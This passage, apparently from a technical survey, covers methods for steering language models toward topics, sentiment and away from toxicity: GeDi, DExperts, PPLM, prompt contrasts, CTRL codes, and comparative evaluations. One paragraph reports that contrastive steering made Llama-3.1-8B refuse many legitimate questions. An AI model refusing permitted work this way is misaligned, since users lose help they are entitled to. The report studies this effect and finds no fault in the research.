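It also means that each new token has less influence as the text grows. If the text so far is evenly balanced and $s=1$, the guide favours "great" over "dull" by a factor of $10^{30/t}$. This factor is $10^{30}$ for the first token, about 32 for the twentieth and about 2 for the hundredth. A larger $s$ strengthens the steering.

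A filter then sets the probability of some tokens to zero. It ranks all tokens by class probability and keeps the highest until they hold at least 20% of the weighted distribution. It also keeps every token with a class probability above 0.8, since such a token almost certainly fits. In the table, "great" alone holds 87% of the weighted distribution, so the filter would remove "dull" and also the harmless "cinematic". Krause and colleagues say that the weighting matters most and that the filter helps to steer more aggressively.

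They always took the most likely of the remaining tokens, with CTRL's repetition penalty of 1.2. They first rescaled the scores so that the highest was always 10. This avoids the penalty's problem with negative scores, at least for tokens with a real chance of being picked.

### Training the guide model

The usual next-token loss is a poor way to train a guide model. With two equally common classes, knowing the class can lower an ideal model's total loss on a text by at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. Training therefore does little to teach the model to tell the classes apart, which is all a guide has to do. Krause and colleagues gave a more general reason: classifiers built from generative models tend to be less accurate than directly trained ones when there is plenty of data.

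They therefore added a second loss, which measures how well the model classifies whole texts when the program applies Bayes' rule to its predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}_d=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(c^{(i)}\mid x^{(i)})$$

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\mathcal{L}_g+(1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_d$$

Here $N$ is the number of training texts, $c^{(i)}$ is the correct code for text $x^{(i)}$, and $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the next-token loss, averaged over tokens and texts. With $\lambda=1$, this is ordinary training of a class-conditional model. The main experiments used $\lambda=0.6$ for sentiment and toxicity and $\lambda=0.8$ for news topics. Lower values made the guides better at classifying text but worse at predicting it. Keeping some of the next-token loss probably helps because the comparison only works if the guide's token probabilities are reliable. Fine-tuning a guide took less than a day on a single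 graphics processor.

With more than two classes, running the guide once per class becomes slow, so Krause and colleagues turned every topic into a yes-or-no question. They put the code "true" or "false" and then the name of a topic in front of each news article, and trained the model on equal numbers of correct and incorrect pairings. To steer towards science, the program compares "true science" with "false science". Since the topic is an ordinary word in the input, a user can also try words that were never topics in training, and this worked for some short prompts.

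The wording of a code mattered somewhat. In early experiments, Krause and colleagues used the word "positive" as the code for negative text and "negative" for positive text. They later swapped the two, because GPT-2 had already learned what the words mean and matching each code to its class can make use of that. By contrast, the scrambled web addresses worked about as well as real ones, but the models in that experiment learned the addresses from scratch.

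### Speed, and the slower alternative

Krause and colleagues measured how long each method took per token when writing texts of 256 tokens. The large model needed 0.060 seconds alone and 0.095 with GeDi, an increase of 58%. Running the guide, which has 345 million parameters, twice per token adds about 46% to the computation of the large model, which has 1.5 billion, so this accounts for most of the extra time. PPLM, an older method, needed 3.116 seconds. At these speeds, a full text would take 15 seconds without guidance, 24 with GeDi and more than 13 minutes with PPLM.

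PPLM (*Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) controls a large model by changing its internal states. It uses a very simple test for the wanted attribute, such as a list of topic words or a classifier with about a thousand parameters. For each new token, PPLM calculates how the stored states for the earlier tokens would have to change to make the attribute more likely. It shifts them slightly in that direction and usually repeats this 3 to 10 times. Other terms in the calculation keep the predictions close to the original model's, because the text would otherwise soon stop making sense. Unlike CTRL, PPLM does not require retraining the large model or choosing a fixed list of codes in advance. But each shift needs a forward and a backward pass through the large model, which makes PPLM slow.

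### Texts that stopped too early

The guide that Krause and colleagues trained against toxicity unexpectedly made some texts very short, breaking them off in the middle of a sentence. This probably happened because the guide could not classify a text as harmless with high confidence while the next word might still be an insult. Ending the text removed that risk, so the end-of-text token got a high class probability.

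They fixed this by adding a bias of 2 in favour of the non-toxic class, which raises its prior probability from 0.50 to 0.88. An unfinished text therefore counts as harmless unless there is evidence against it. Suppose that, without the bias, ending the text gives a non-toxic probability of 0.90 and continuing with a neutral word gives 0.50. With an exponent of 30, the guide favours ending by a factor of about 45 million. With the bias, the probabilities become 0.985 and 0.88, and the factor drops to about 29.

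The filter kept every token with a class probability above 0.8. With the new prior, this would include neutral tokens and even mildly suspicious ones. Krause and colleagues therefore raised the threshold to 0.97, which now takes almost exactly as much evidence to reach as 0.8 did before.

### DExperts: two models instead of two codes

In 2021, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used the same kind of contrast without any codes. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on wanted text, the expert, and another on unwanted text, the anti-expert. If $P$ is the large model's distribution and $P^+$ and $P^-$ are those of the expert and the anti-expert, the next token comes from

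$$\tilde P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\propto P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P^+(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{P^-(x_t\mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The program can calculate this by adding $\alpha(z^+-z^-)$ to the large model's scores, where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the scores from the two smaller models. Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 2.0 to avoid toxicity and to 3.2 for positive sentiment. They steered towards negative sentiment with the same pair of models by setting $\alpha$ to −3.2.

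With the invented numbers from the table and $\alpha=1$, "great" becomes ten times as likely relative to "cinematic", and "dull" ten times less likely, so the vocabulary of film reviews cancels here as well. The ratio in DExperts has no upper limit, whereas GeDi's class probability cannot exceed 1, so with an exponent of 1 GeDi could never favour a wanted word over a neutral one by more than a factor of 2. The DExperts ratio also depends only on the next token, given the text so far, while GeDi weighs the whole text. Steering with DExperts therefore doesn't weaken as the text gets longer or once it clearly belongs to the wanted class.

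A ratio without a limit can go badly wrong for rare tokens. If the expert gives a nonsensical token a probability of one in a million and the anti-expert one in a billion, the ratio is 1,000, although neither estimate means much. Liu and colleagues therefore allowed only the large model's most likely tokens, which together covered 90% of its probability. The expert and anti-expert could reorder these tokens but not add others. For GPT-3, OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, so the method used those.

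The expert also helps separate toxicity from the general style of online comments. To reduce toxicity, Liu and colleagues trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had called toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million that no annotator had. Even harmless comments are written differently from the web pages GPT-2 was trained on, but both small models learn this style, so its effect largely cancels out. When Liu and colleagues used the anti-expert alone, with the large model in the expert's place, the text was less fluent and less varied, probably because the method now also steered away from the style of online comments.

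DExperts can work with little data. Its sentiment models were each trained on fewer than 5,000 film reviews, and fine-tuning took at most about three minutes per model. Generating 20 tokens with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 took 0.094 seconds unguided and 0.186 to 0.334 seconds with DExperts, depending on the size of its two smaller models. GeDi took 0.276 seconds, slightly longer than DExperts with small models the same size as GeDi's guide.

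Liu and colleagues concluded that combining the models' predictions directly steers better than first converting them into class probabilities. Their comparison does not isolate that step, because the two methods also differed in their training data and filters. For sentiment, they checked the effect of the data by retraining GeDi on the film reviews they used for their own method, and it did slightly worse than with its original reviews.

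### Prompts in place of codes

Both methods need labelled text and a fine-tuned model for every attribute. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, needed neither. They compared a model's normal predictions with its predictions after a sentence announcing that the following text contains, for example, a threat. If a word became more likely after the announcement, the program reduced its probability by a factor that depended on the increase. It did not scale down the other words. The announcement serves as an anti-code, although the model was not trained to use it as one.

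This works only if the model already links the description to the right kind of text. Schick and colleagues checked this by asking models whether texts had attributes such as threats or profanity, and comparing the answers with those of an automatic classifier. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance. The 1.5-billion-parameter version agreed with the classifier 72.7% of the time on average, and an 11-billion-parameter T5 model 87.3% of the time. A trained code does not depend on such prior knowledge, which made it the safer choice for small models.

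*Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction* (Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen, 2022) puts prompts directly into GeDi's formula. It replaces the code with a list of kind sentences (one was "Everyone loves kittens") and the anti-code with a list of racist, sexist and vulgar ones. The same model could supply all the predictions, running three times per token. The class probability uses only the candidate token, not the evidence from earlier tokens, so it needs no adjustment for length.

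The unpleasant list was about 900 tokens long, nearly filling the 1,024 tokens such models could read at once. Wingate and colleagues therefore trained a few vectors to have the same effect on the model's predictions as the whole list. A single vector reduced toxicity at least as well as the full text. This vector is very close to a control code, since it is one learned token that stands for a kind of text, but it took only a few hours to train and left the model unchanged. The approach had a weaker effect on larger models, and small models were the best guides for models of every size.

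Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, took a similar formula from image generation. They start, as GeDi does, by multiplying a model's distribution by a class probability with an exponent, $P(w)\,P(c\mid w)^{\gamma}$, where $w$ is the text and $c$ is now the prompt. By Bayes' rule, $P(c\mid w)$ is proportional to $P(w\mid c)/P(w)$, so the product becomes

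$$\hat P(w\mid c)\propto\frac{P(w\mid c)^{\gamma}}{P(w)^{\gamma-1}}$$

Without a separate classifier, the program runs one model twice, with and without the prompt, and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. With $\gamma=1$ this is ordinary prompting, and higher values make the output follow the prompt more closely. An image model has to be trained to work without a description, so its developers leave the description out of some training examples, as Sennrich and colleagues had done with half of their politeness tags. Most language models don't need this training because they can start from any piece of text. CTRL would have been an exception because it always needed a code.

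A user can also replace the empty prompt with a negative one, which then acts as the anti-code. Sanchez and colleagues tested this with a chatbot called GPT4All, contrasting its standard instructions with an edited version that asked, for example, for a sad reply. They collected 611 votes from 71 people. At $\gamma=3$, people judged the guided reply better than the ordinary one at following the edited instructions 75% of the time, and the guided reply was just as relevant to the user's question. Relevance declined from $\gamma=4$.

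Stronger guidance also made the output less varied. On a set of 164 programming tasks, a small code-writing model solved 11.0% on the first attempt without guidance, 11.8% at $\gamma=1.1$ and 8.6% at $\gamma=2$. With 100 attempts per task, guidance never helped this model, and the share of solved tasks fell from 22.0% to 17.6% at $\gamma=2$. The method also doubles the computation. Sanchez and colleagues argue that it can still be worthwhile, because a guided model often did about as well as an unguided one twice its size. They found no significant difference between the two in five of nine tests, and each did better in two of the remaining four.

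### The contrast in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now treat these methods as one family. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) defines contrastive decoding as choosing tokens by a weighted difference between two sets of scores. It lists DExperts alongside a method that contrasts two opposite safety prompts and one that compares predictions with and without a supporting document.

Some versions don't target any attribute. The best-known one subtracts a weak model's predictions from a strong model's to remove the generic phrases that both tend to produce. A cut-off much like the one in DExperts limits the choice to tokens that are plausible under the strong model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the method's drawbacks as the extra computation of running two models, its sensitivity to the choice of weak model, and the need to tune the cut-off. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic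 Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) uses this contrast between a better and a worse model to generate training text.

Much recent work on steering contrasts two prompts in a single model. *G2* (2025), which uses such prompts to make a model's answers more varied, notes that separate models give a stronger contrast. However, a single model needs fewer resources to run and avoids mismatched vocabularies.

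Today's models follow instructions far better than GPT-2 did, but a prompt can still have too little effect when it conflicts with what a model learned in training. In *PromptCD*, Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026) told a version of Llama 2 that the official language of France was English and then asked a question that depended on this. The score for "English" rose from 12.2 to 17.1 and the score for "French" fell from 19.3 to 17.6, so the model still answered "French". Adding another tenth of each change to the scores would have reversed the answer. Bi and colleagues therefore contrast a prompt that encourages the wanted behaviour with one that discourages it, and report improvements in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

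Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, again tested the contrast between custom and standard instructions, this time on five newer models. One of them, Qwen-2.5-14B, solved 91% of a set of school maths problems even when told to act as a weak student. Adding the contrast once ($\alpha=1$, equivalent to $\gamma=2$ in the earlier formula) reduced this to 31.5%, and $\alpha=2$ reduced it to 11%. But accuracy also fell when the model was supposed to be a strong student, from 92.5% to 75.5% at $\alpha=2$.

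Dong and colleagues also tested whether assistants limited to one subject, such as medicine, would refuse questions about other subjects. Llama-3.1-8B refused 18% of ordinary off-topic questions without the contrast, 61% at $\alpha=1$ and 81% at $\alpha=2$. Acceptance of legitimate questions fell in all five models, although Dong and colleagues write that the models accepted them as before. For the Llama model, acceptance fell from 99% to 73% at $\alpha=1$ and 44% at $\alpha=2$. The method needs access to a model's scores, so they tested it only on models with published weights.

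## How well the codes steered topic, style and task

Other researchers supplied the counts missing from the CTRL paper, mostly to compare CTRL with their own methods. CTRL's scores depended heavily on whether it had a code for what they wanted to measure.

### Five topics and two ratings, 2019

Later in 2019, Dathathri and colleagues compared CTRL with PPLM, their method of steering GPT-2 by adjusting its internal states. They had used word lists to define seven topics for PPLM. CTRL had a suitable code for five of them: `Legal`, `Politics`, `Science`, `Technologies` (for computers) and `Christianity` (for religion). It had none for space or the military. For positive and negative sentiment, they used the `Reviews` code with a rating of 5.0 or 1.0.

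Every text started from a short neutral opening, such as "In summary" for topics or "The chicken" for sentiment. CTRL's near-greedy decoding gives only one text per opening, so the test had 20 texts for each topic and 15 for each sentiment. Dathathri and colleagues paired each one with a PPLM text that had the same opening and asked three people, who weren't told which model wrote which, which text fitted the topic or sentiment better. They could also answer "both" or "neither", and the majority answer counted.

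CTRL's texts matched the topic in 50 of 100 cases and PPLM's in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Results varied far more between topics than between methods.

| Topic | CTRL | Unguided GPT-2 | PPLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 100% | 5% | 54% |
| Politics | 50% | 20% | 69% |
| Science | 40% | 24% | 62% |
| Computers | 35% | 8% | 64% |
| Legal | 25% | 7% | 41% |

The last two columns are only roughly comparable with the first because they come from a larger test in which Dathathri and colleagues compared versions of GPT-2.

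Percentages based on only 20 texts are imprecise. Five successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 9% and 49%. But the gap between religion and law is too wide to be luck. One possible reason is that posts in a Christian forum nearly always mention God, whereas someone asking for legal advice may mostly describe a quarrel with a landlord. Such a post might not look much like law next to a PPLM text full of words from a legal word list.

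The comparison also slightly favored PPLM, which generated several texts for each opening and kept the one that its own attribute model rated highest. In the larger test, this selection raised PPLM's sentiment score from 39.6% to 73.7%. CTRL generated only one text per opening and still did about as well, scoring 76.7% to PPLM's 70.0% when people compared the two directly.

An automatic classifier put 96.6% of CTRL's texts in the requested sentiment class, 20 points more than the human judges did. For PPLM the gap was only 5 points. The classifier was trained on film reviews, and CTRL's codes called for product reviews, so CTRL's texts probably resembled the classifier's training data. Many later tests of control codes had no human judges, and their scores may be too high for the same reason.

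### Four news topics and a guide

A CTRL user can only use the codes the model was trained with. With GeDi, anyone with labelled text can add new codes by training a small guide model. To test it on topics, Krause and colleagues trained a guide on news articles sorted into business, science and technology, sports, and world news, then used it to steer the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. Each generated text continued the start of a real news article, which was often about a different topic from the one being steered toward. Human judges rated 100 texts per topic from each model, scoring relevance to the topic from 1 to 5 and writing quality from 1 to 4.

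| Topic | Relevance, unguided | Relevance, guided | Quality, unguided | Quality, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1.95 | 4.41 | 3.44 | 3.21 |
| Science and technology | 1.97 | 3.45 | 3.63 | 3.58 |
| Sports | 1.31 | 3.81 | 3.49 | 3.44 |
| World | 2.75 | 3.99 | 3.44 | 3.39 |

Relevance rose by 1.2 to 2.5 points, and quality fell noticeably only for business texts. The guide often steered the text towards the topic even when the opening didn't suit it. For example, a story that began with Audi introducing something became one about stock-car racing under "sports" and one about armoured cars for the Iraqi army under "world".

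When Krause and colleagues trained the guide only to predict the next token, a separate classifier put 61% of the guided texts in the requested class. Adding a loss that rewards correct classification raised this to 74%. They picked the better guide for the human test.

### Codes for a logical relation

The news scores are for codes contrasted with an anti-code, using the strong weighting described earlier, so they don't show what a code can do by itself. Krause and colleagues also tested direct conditional generation, with codes that stood for something more abstract than a topic. They fine-tuned the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 on pairs of sentences. One code meant that the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), and another meant that it contradicts the first. Given a new first sentence and a code, the model had to write a suitable second one.

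Annotators read 300 results from each model, half for each code, and classified each as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Neutral results counted as failures. A model whose output did not depend on the code could score at most 50%.

Label fidelity was 75.3% with ordinary training. With the mixed loss, it was 81.8% when the next-token loss had three quarters of the weight, and between 79% and 80% when that weight was lower. The annotators found the sentences about equally acceptable for both losses. With 300 texts per model, the 6.5-point gain is borderline statistically significant, but all four models trained with the mixed loss did better than the ordinary one.

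A code can stand for a relation between two texts, and a small model will produce text that fits the relation about four times in five. Adding "not" is often enough to contradict a sentence, which makes the task easier. But neither code is tied to a subject or source, so the model couldn't succeed just by imitating a website's style.

### Codes that never occurred in training

The news guide could also steer GPT-2 towards topics outside its four labels, including space, history, education, cars and climate. This worked very well after a short, neutral opening such as "In a shocking finding" and less well after longer ones. Krause and colleagues tried it only with topic words that are a single token, as the training labels were.

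CTRL received the same opening with the codes `History`, `Space` and `Education`, none of which it had learned. Under `History`, it wrote about what the human body can produce and why people need to eat, then broke down into strings of repeated letters and laughter. Under `Education`, it wrote about overweight children, then moved on to a post by an atheist. The result under `Space` was somewhat better. It included a claim about how long the human body can survive in space, then moved on to people who fall ill on holiday.

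Krause and colleagues attribute their guide's success to what GPT-2 had already learned about the meanings of words. CTRL had also learned what "history" means, but every sequence in its training began with one of about 50 codes, so it was never trained to treat any other word in that position as an instruction. The guide may also work better because it doesn't have to write the text itself.

Nobody scored these texts, so they show only that unseen codes can work in one system and fail in another. Texts that stayed on topic could also be inaccurate. GeDi's text about history described Wild Bill Hickok, who was born in 1837, as a soldier in the American Revolution.

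### Narrower codes for CTRL

Users can also fine-tune CTRL to add codes it lacks. *Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation* (Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych, 2020) did this for arguments about eight disputed subjects, including nuclear energy, school uniforms and the death penalty. Each code combined the subject, the side, and the aspect that the argument should address. Given `Nuclear Energy CON cancer`, the model should produce a sentence against nuclear energy that deals with cancer.

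Nobody had labelled enough arguments by subject, stance and aspect, so Schiller and colleagues built the training data with classifiers. They collected up to 1.5 million documents per subject, from a web crawl for one model and from Reddit comments for another. One set of classifiers picked out the sentences that argued for or against the subject. Another, trained on 5,032 arguments whose aspects crowd workers had marked, found the aspect of each sentence. The team then grouped sentences with the same code into training documents of 15 to 1,500 arguments. Fine-tuning on 1.6 million sentences took about five days on one graphics processor.

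At first, the model tended to treat the code as the start of a sentence and complete it with a short phrase. Adding a full stop or colon after the code solved this.

The team generated 7,991 arguments and checked whether the requested aspect, or a synonym, appeared in each. It appeared in 79% of the arguments from the Reddit model and 74% of those from the web model. They also trained a third model on the same kind of text without sorting it by aspect. When they gave this model aspects as codes, only 8% of its arguments mentioned them. This comparison comes closer than any other test here to isolating the effect of the label, although the third model also had less to learn from, because 79% of the aspects in its training data each occurred in only one argument.

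Searching for a word is a lenient test, since a sentence can mention cost without making a point about it. Whether a sentence argues for or against something is harder to verify. The team used the same classifier that had labelled the training data, and it labelled 14 to 16% of the generated sentences as non-arguments. For the rest, its labels matched the codes with an F1 of about 0.8, a score that combines missed and false detections and is 1 for perfect agreement.

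In a second, less circular experiment, Schiller and colleagues trained a new classifier to recognise which side an argument takes, using only generated sentences labelled with their control codes, and tested it on arguments labelled by people. It scored 0.64, compared with 0.70 for a classifier trained on human-labelled arguments about the same subjects. Most of the generated sentences must therefore have taken the side their codes specified. The classifiers that labelled the language model's training data had scored only between 0.70 and 0.77, so the method seems to work despite a fair number of wrong labels.

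Because the code had separate parts for topic, stance and aspect, changing only the stance could produce a counterargument. Schiller and colleagues started with the argument that school uniforms are expensive, used their software to detect its aspect, and switched the stance to give `school uniforms PRO expensive`. The model replied that a uniform costs little more than an ordinary shirt and shorts. The researchers showed only a few such replies and did not score them.

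Codes can also name a task. In *PatentTransformer-2*, Lee and Hsiang (2020) trained versions of GPT-2 from scratch on American patents, with tags for titles, abstracts and claims (the passages that define what the patent protects). Other tags were for turning one part into another, such as a title into an abstract. For each conversion, they measured how similar 1,000 outputs were in meaning to the real text. On patents from 2017, which the models had not seen, their best model's abstracts were on average 70% similar to the real ones when it was given the title and 80% when it was given a claim. Lee and Hsiang don't report the similarity of two unrelated patents or how often the model wrote the wrong kind of text, so the scores are better evidence of how much a title reveals than of whether the tags worked.

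### Twelve systems under one protocol

Research groups chose their own prompts and classifiers, so their scores can't be compared directly. Lorandi and Belz (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, tested 12 systems under the same conditions. In September 2023 they searched an archive of language technology research and found 44 papers on controlling sentiment, topic or keywords. Only ten came with both code and a trained model. They kept eight of those and added CTRL and PPLM, which most of the papers used for comparison. They also added two models that follow written instructions, Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B. All 12 systems therefore date from 2023 or earlier.

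Lorandi and Belz ran each system three times on 7,231 prompts from four collections, with the settings its developers had used. For every prompt, they asked for a text in each class. Their main measure, control effectiveness, is label fidelity averaged over three classifiers. They used no human judges. Random guessing would score 50% on sentiment and 25% on the four news topics.

| System | How it steers | Sentiment | Topic |
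|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | Trained vectors in front of the prompt | 92.6% | 84.3% |
| DisCup | Trained vectors in front of the prompt | 91.5% | Not tested |
| GeDi | A guide that contrasts two codes | 91.2% | 84.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | A written instruction | 90.7% | 55.6% |
| Falcon 40B | A written instruction | 79.8% | 45.9% |
| PPLM | Changes to internal states | 73.8% | 72.1% |
| BOLT | Learned adjustments to token scores | 63.6% | Not tested |
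| CAT-PAW | Steering that varies in strength from token to token | 61.1% | 62.0% |
| DExperts | An expert and an anti-expert | 50.4% | Not tested |
| CTRL | Control codes | Not tested | 40.6% |

The most successful systems were GeDi and two that put trained vectors in front of the text. These vectors are much like the ones Wingate and colleagues used in place of long prompts.

CTRL came last on topic, but this result reflects the test as much as the model. Lorandi and Belz had to match the four news topics to CTRL's existing codes. They used `Fitness` for sports and `Finance` and `Legal` for business, and found no code for world news. A convincing post about exercise routines would count as a failure if the classifiers expected a match report. Lorandi and Belz also list a code "Technology" for science and technology, whereas Dathathri and colleagues' test used `Technologies`. If they typed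 the code as they list it, CTRL received one it was not trained on.

GeDi, by contrast, had an advantage because Krause and colleagues had trained its guide on the same news collection as the three topic classifiers, so "business" meant the same thing in both. PPLM's and CAT-PAW's scores also overstate their performance, because the only news topic with an equivalent in either system was science and technology, the easiest topic for every system.

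CTRL's texts were also very repetitive. Only 8.5% of their three-word sequences were unique, compared with 59% to 89% for the other systems in the topic test. Yet CTRL had the best score for fluency, which Lorandi and Belz measured by how well other language models could predict the text. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so the repetition may explain the high fluency score.

The choice of classifier could change a score considerably. Two of the sentiment classifiers put 95.0% and 97.6% of GeDi's texts in the requested class, but the third put only 81.0% there. The third classifier had labelled 85.7% of a standard set of reviews correctly. If only one classifier had been used, GeDi could have ranked first or below Llama 2, depending on which one it was.

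The remaining two systems were evaluated in other tests. C BART, which inserts required words into a sentence, included all four requested keywords every time, while Llama 2 and Falcon did so in fewer than 30% of their texts. Multi CTG was included in a test that required both a sentiment and a topic, where guessing would get both right 12.5% of the time. Prior CTG got both right in 53.9% of its texts, well below its scores for either attribute alone. In this test it got the sentiment right 85.5% of the time and the topic 64.9%. Multiplying these rates gives 55%, close to the combined score, so the errors were roughly independent, and most of the loss came from weaker control of topic.

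Llama 2 nearly matched GeDi on sentiment when given only an instruction, but it needed about 138 GB of memory, compared with 9 GB for GeDi. It did much worse on topics, and adding two examples to the instruction lowered its scores on both. Lorandi and Belz conclude that specialised systems outperform general language models. That was a fair conclusion in 2023, but models have since become so much better at following instructions that the result is weak evidence about prompting in 2026.

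### Published scores and repeated ones

Lorandi and Belz could compare their results with published ones on the same prompts for six of the systems, but not for CTRL or GeDi.

| System and attribute | Published | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG, sentiment | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| Prior CTG, topic | 97.8% | 89.7% |
| DisCup, sentiment | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| BOLT, sentiment | 80.1% | 64.9% |
| DExperts, sentiment | 95.4% | 50.5% |
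| PPLM, sentiment | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| CAT-PAW, sentiment | 52.1% | 65.2% |
| CAT-PAW, topic | 49.1% | 76.5% |

Five of the eight scores fell and three rose. Lorandi and Belz take this as a sign that published claims may substantially misrepresent what such systems can do. Published scores were a poor guide to the repeated ones, with a correlation of only 0.31, which gives their view some support. The evidence for a general decline is weaker. The scores fell by 4.3 points on average, but entirely because of DExperts. The other seven rose by an average of 1.5 points.

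DExperts scored 50.5%, which is what a system would get if it ignored the request, while Liu and colleagues had measured 95.4% on the same prompts. Multi CTG's results were just as close to chance, at 50.1% for sentiment, 24.9% for topic and 12.5% for both. Even a method that works badly would normally score a little above chance, so it seems more likely that these two systems were never given the requested class in the new test, for example because the program used the same setting for every class. Lorandi and Belz don't discuss this possibility, so their result is weak evidence against DExperts.

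### What the working codes had in common

Codes worked best when the training data had a label for the class the user wanted. CTRL's `Christianity` code reliably produced religious text because it had labelled a whole forum's text in training, but `Fitness` was a poor substitute for a sports news code. After CTRL was fine-tuned on codes for specific aspects of an argument, it usually mentioned the right aspect. Its low scores with codes meant for other classes were therefore due more to a poor choice of labels than to a weakness in conditioning on labels.

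The labels could be quite abstract, such as entailment and contradiction, and could come from classifiers that made many errors. But the model had to be trained on enough examples of each code. Only GeDi's guide worked with codes it had no examples of, and the evidence for that is a handful of samples.

None of these tests supplied the other thing missing from the CTRL paper, a comparison with an equally large model trained without codes.

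## Codes for toxicity and bias put to the test, 2020 and 2021

CTRL had no code for toxicity, because websites don't label their pages as abusive. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used an automatic classifier to label the text instead. They trained a version of GPT-2 on the labels and compared it with the same model without them, which the tests of topic and sentiment codes had not done. The labels made very little difference. These experiments used models from 2018 to 2020, so the scores are now of historical interest, but the arithmetic that helps explain them applies to models of any size.

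### A hundred thousand unfinished sentences

Gehman and colleagues wanted prompts like those people might give an autocomplete program, so they took sentences from OpenWebText, the collection of web pages marked with the `Links` code in CTRL's training data. They scored the sentences with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, which defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Its toxicity score, from 0 to 1, estimates the probability that a text is toxic.

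Few sentences on the web are toxic, so the team drew 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They split each sentence in half, scored the halves separately, and used the first half as the prompt. About 22,000 prompts scored 0.5 or more, which the team counted as toxic, and 77,000 scored less.

Many of the non-toxic prompts are harder than they look. Half of the original sentences were toxic, but fewer than a quarter of the prompts are, so at least a third of the non-toxic prompts must be the harmless beginnings of toxic sentences. One example, "So, I'm starting to think she's full", contains no rude word but has an obvious rude continuation.

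Each model generated 25 continuations per prompt, of up to 20 tokens each. The main measure, expected maximum toxicity, is the highest toxicity score among the 25, averaged over all prompts. Because it measures the worst case, a model can score badly even if most of its output is harmless. Gehman and colleagues also counted how often at least one of the 25 was toxic. For the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, this happened with 48% of the non-toxic prompts. If all those prompts were equally risky, a rate of about one toxic continuation in 39 would produce that figure.

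Larger models did not produce less toxic text. On non-toxic prompts, the expected maximum toxicity was 0.51 for the small GPT-2 and 0.52 for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. CTRL also scored 0.52 with its `Links` code, and only slightly less with `Wikipedia`.

The detector makes mistakes and tends to overrate the toxicity of text in African American English. On 100 texts by GPT-2, its classifications matched those of three of the researchers 80% of the time.

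### A token against clean text

To build the token model, Gehman and colleagues took a random sample of about 150,000 OpenWebText documents and put a "toxic" or "non-toxic" token in front of each one. They trained the small GPT-2 on this sample for three passes, then put the non-toxic token in front of every prompt.

They compared this with other ways to make GPT-2 less toxic. The simplest was to train it further on about 150,000 of the least toxic documents, without tokens. A word filter blocked a list of swearwords and slurs. Another method learned how strongly each word was associated with toxic text and adjusted its score accordingly, regardless of context. The last was PPLM, the slow method that adjusts a model's internal states as it generates text. For comparison, the team also trained a copy of GPT-2 on the most toxic documents.

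| Version of GPT-2 | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts with a toxic continuation | Toxic prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.51 | 0.75 | 48% | 88% |
| Non-toxic token | 0.49 | 0.73 | 44% | 84% |
| Word filter | 0.48 | 0.68 | 43% | 81% |
| Adjusted word scores | 0.46 | 0.70 | 39% | 80% |
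| Trained on clean text | 0.37 | 0.57 | 23% | 59% |
| PPLM | 0.32 | 0.52 | 17% | 49% |
| Trained on toxic text | 0.69 | 0.85 | 77% | 96% |

The token reduced toxicity very little, though the test used enough prompts to rule out chance. A list of banned words did slightly better. Training on clean text reduced toxicity about seven times as much as the token did on non-toxic prompts and nine times as much on toxic ones. The token was no better at preserving general quality, since perplexity on ordinary web text rose from 18.0 to 18.9 with the token and to 18.6 after training on clean text.

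PPLM's lead is less certain than it appears in the table. PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for GPT-2, so Gehman and colleagues generated only 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25. The worst of 10 continuations tends to be less toxic than the worst of 25. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, this change alone would lower the unchanged GPT-2's 48% to 23%. Since some prompts are riskier than others, the real figure would be between 23% and 48%. PPLM also chose from only the ten most likely tokens at each step, while the other methods chose from a set covering 90% of the probability.

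No method reliably prevented toxic text. The team found 327 prompts that led every model to produce at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, and others ended in an opening quotation mark or partway through a common phrase.

### Was the test fair to the token?

The token model and the clean-text model received about the same amount of further training, but on different documents. The clean-text model trained on the least toxic 2% of OpenWebText, where every document had a toxicity score of 0.032 or less. The token model trained on a random sample of 150,000 documents. Only about 2% of OpenWebText is toxic by the usual cut-off of 0.5, so roughly 3,000 of those documents would have been toxic.

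Gehman and colleagues don't give the toxicity score above which a document received the toxic token. If they used 0.5, as they did elsewhere, the non-toxic token covered recipes as well as fairly heated arguments with scores of 0.4. In that case it excluded only the most toxic 2% of documents, while the other model trained on the least toxic 2%. Even a model that had learned the token's meaning perfectly would then write ordinary web text when given it, leaving out only the most toxic kind.

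The training loss also gave the model very little reason to learn the difference. The average amount that a label can save is limited by its entropy, and the entropy of a label that marks 2% of documents is

$$H(C)=-0.02\ln 0.02-0.98\ln 0.98\approx 0.078+0.020=0.098$$

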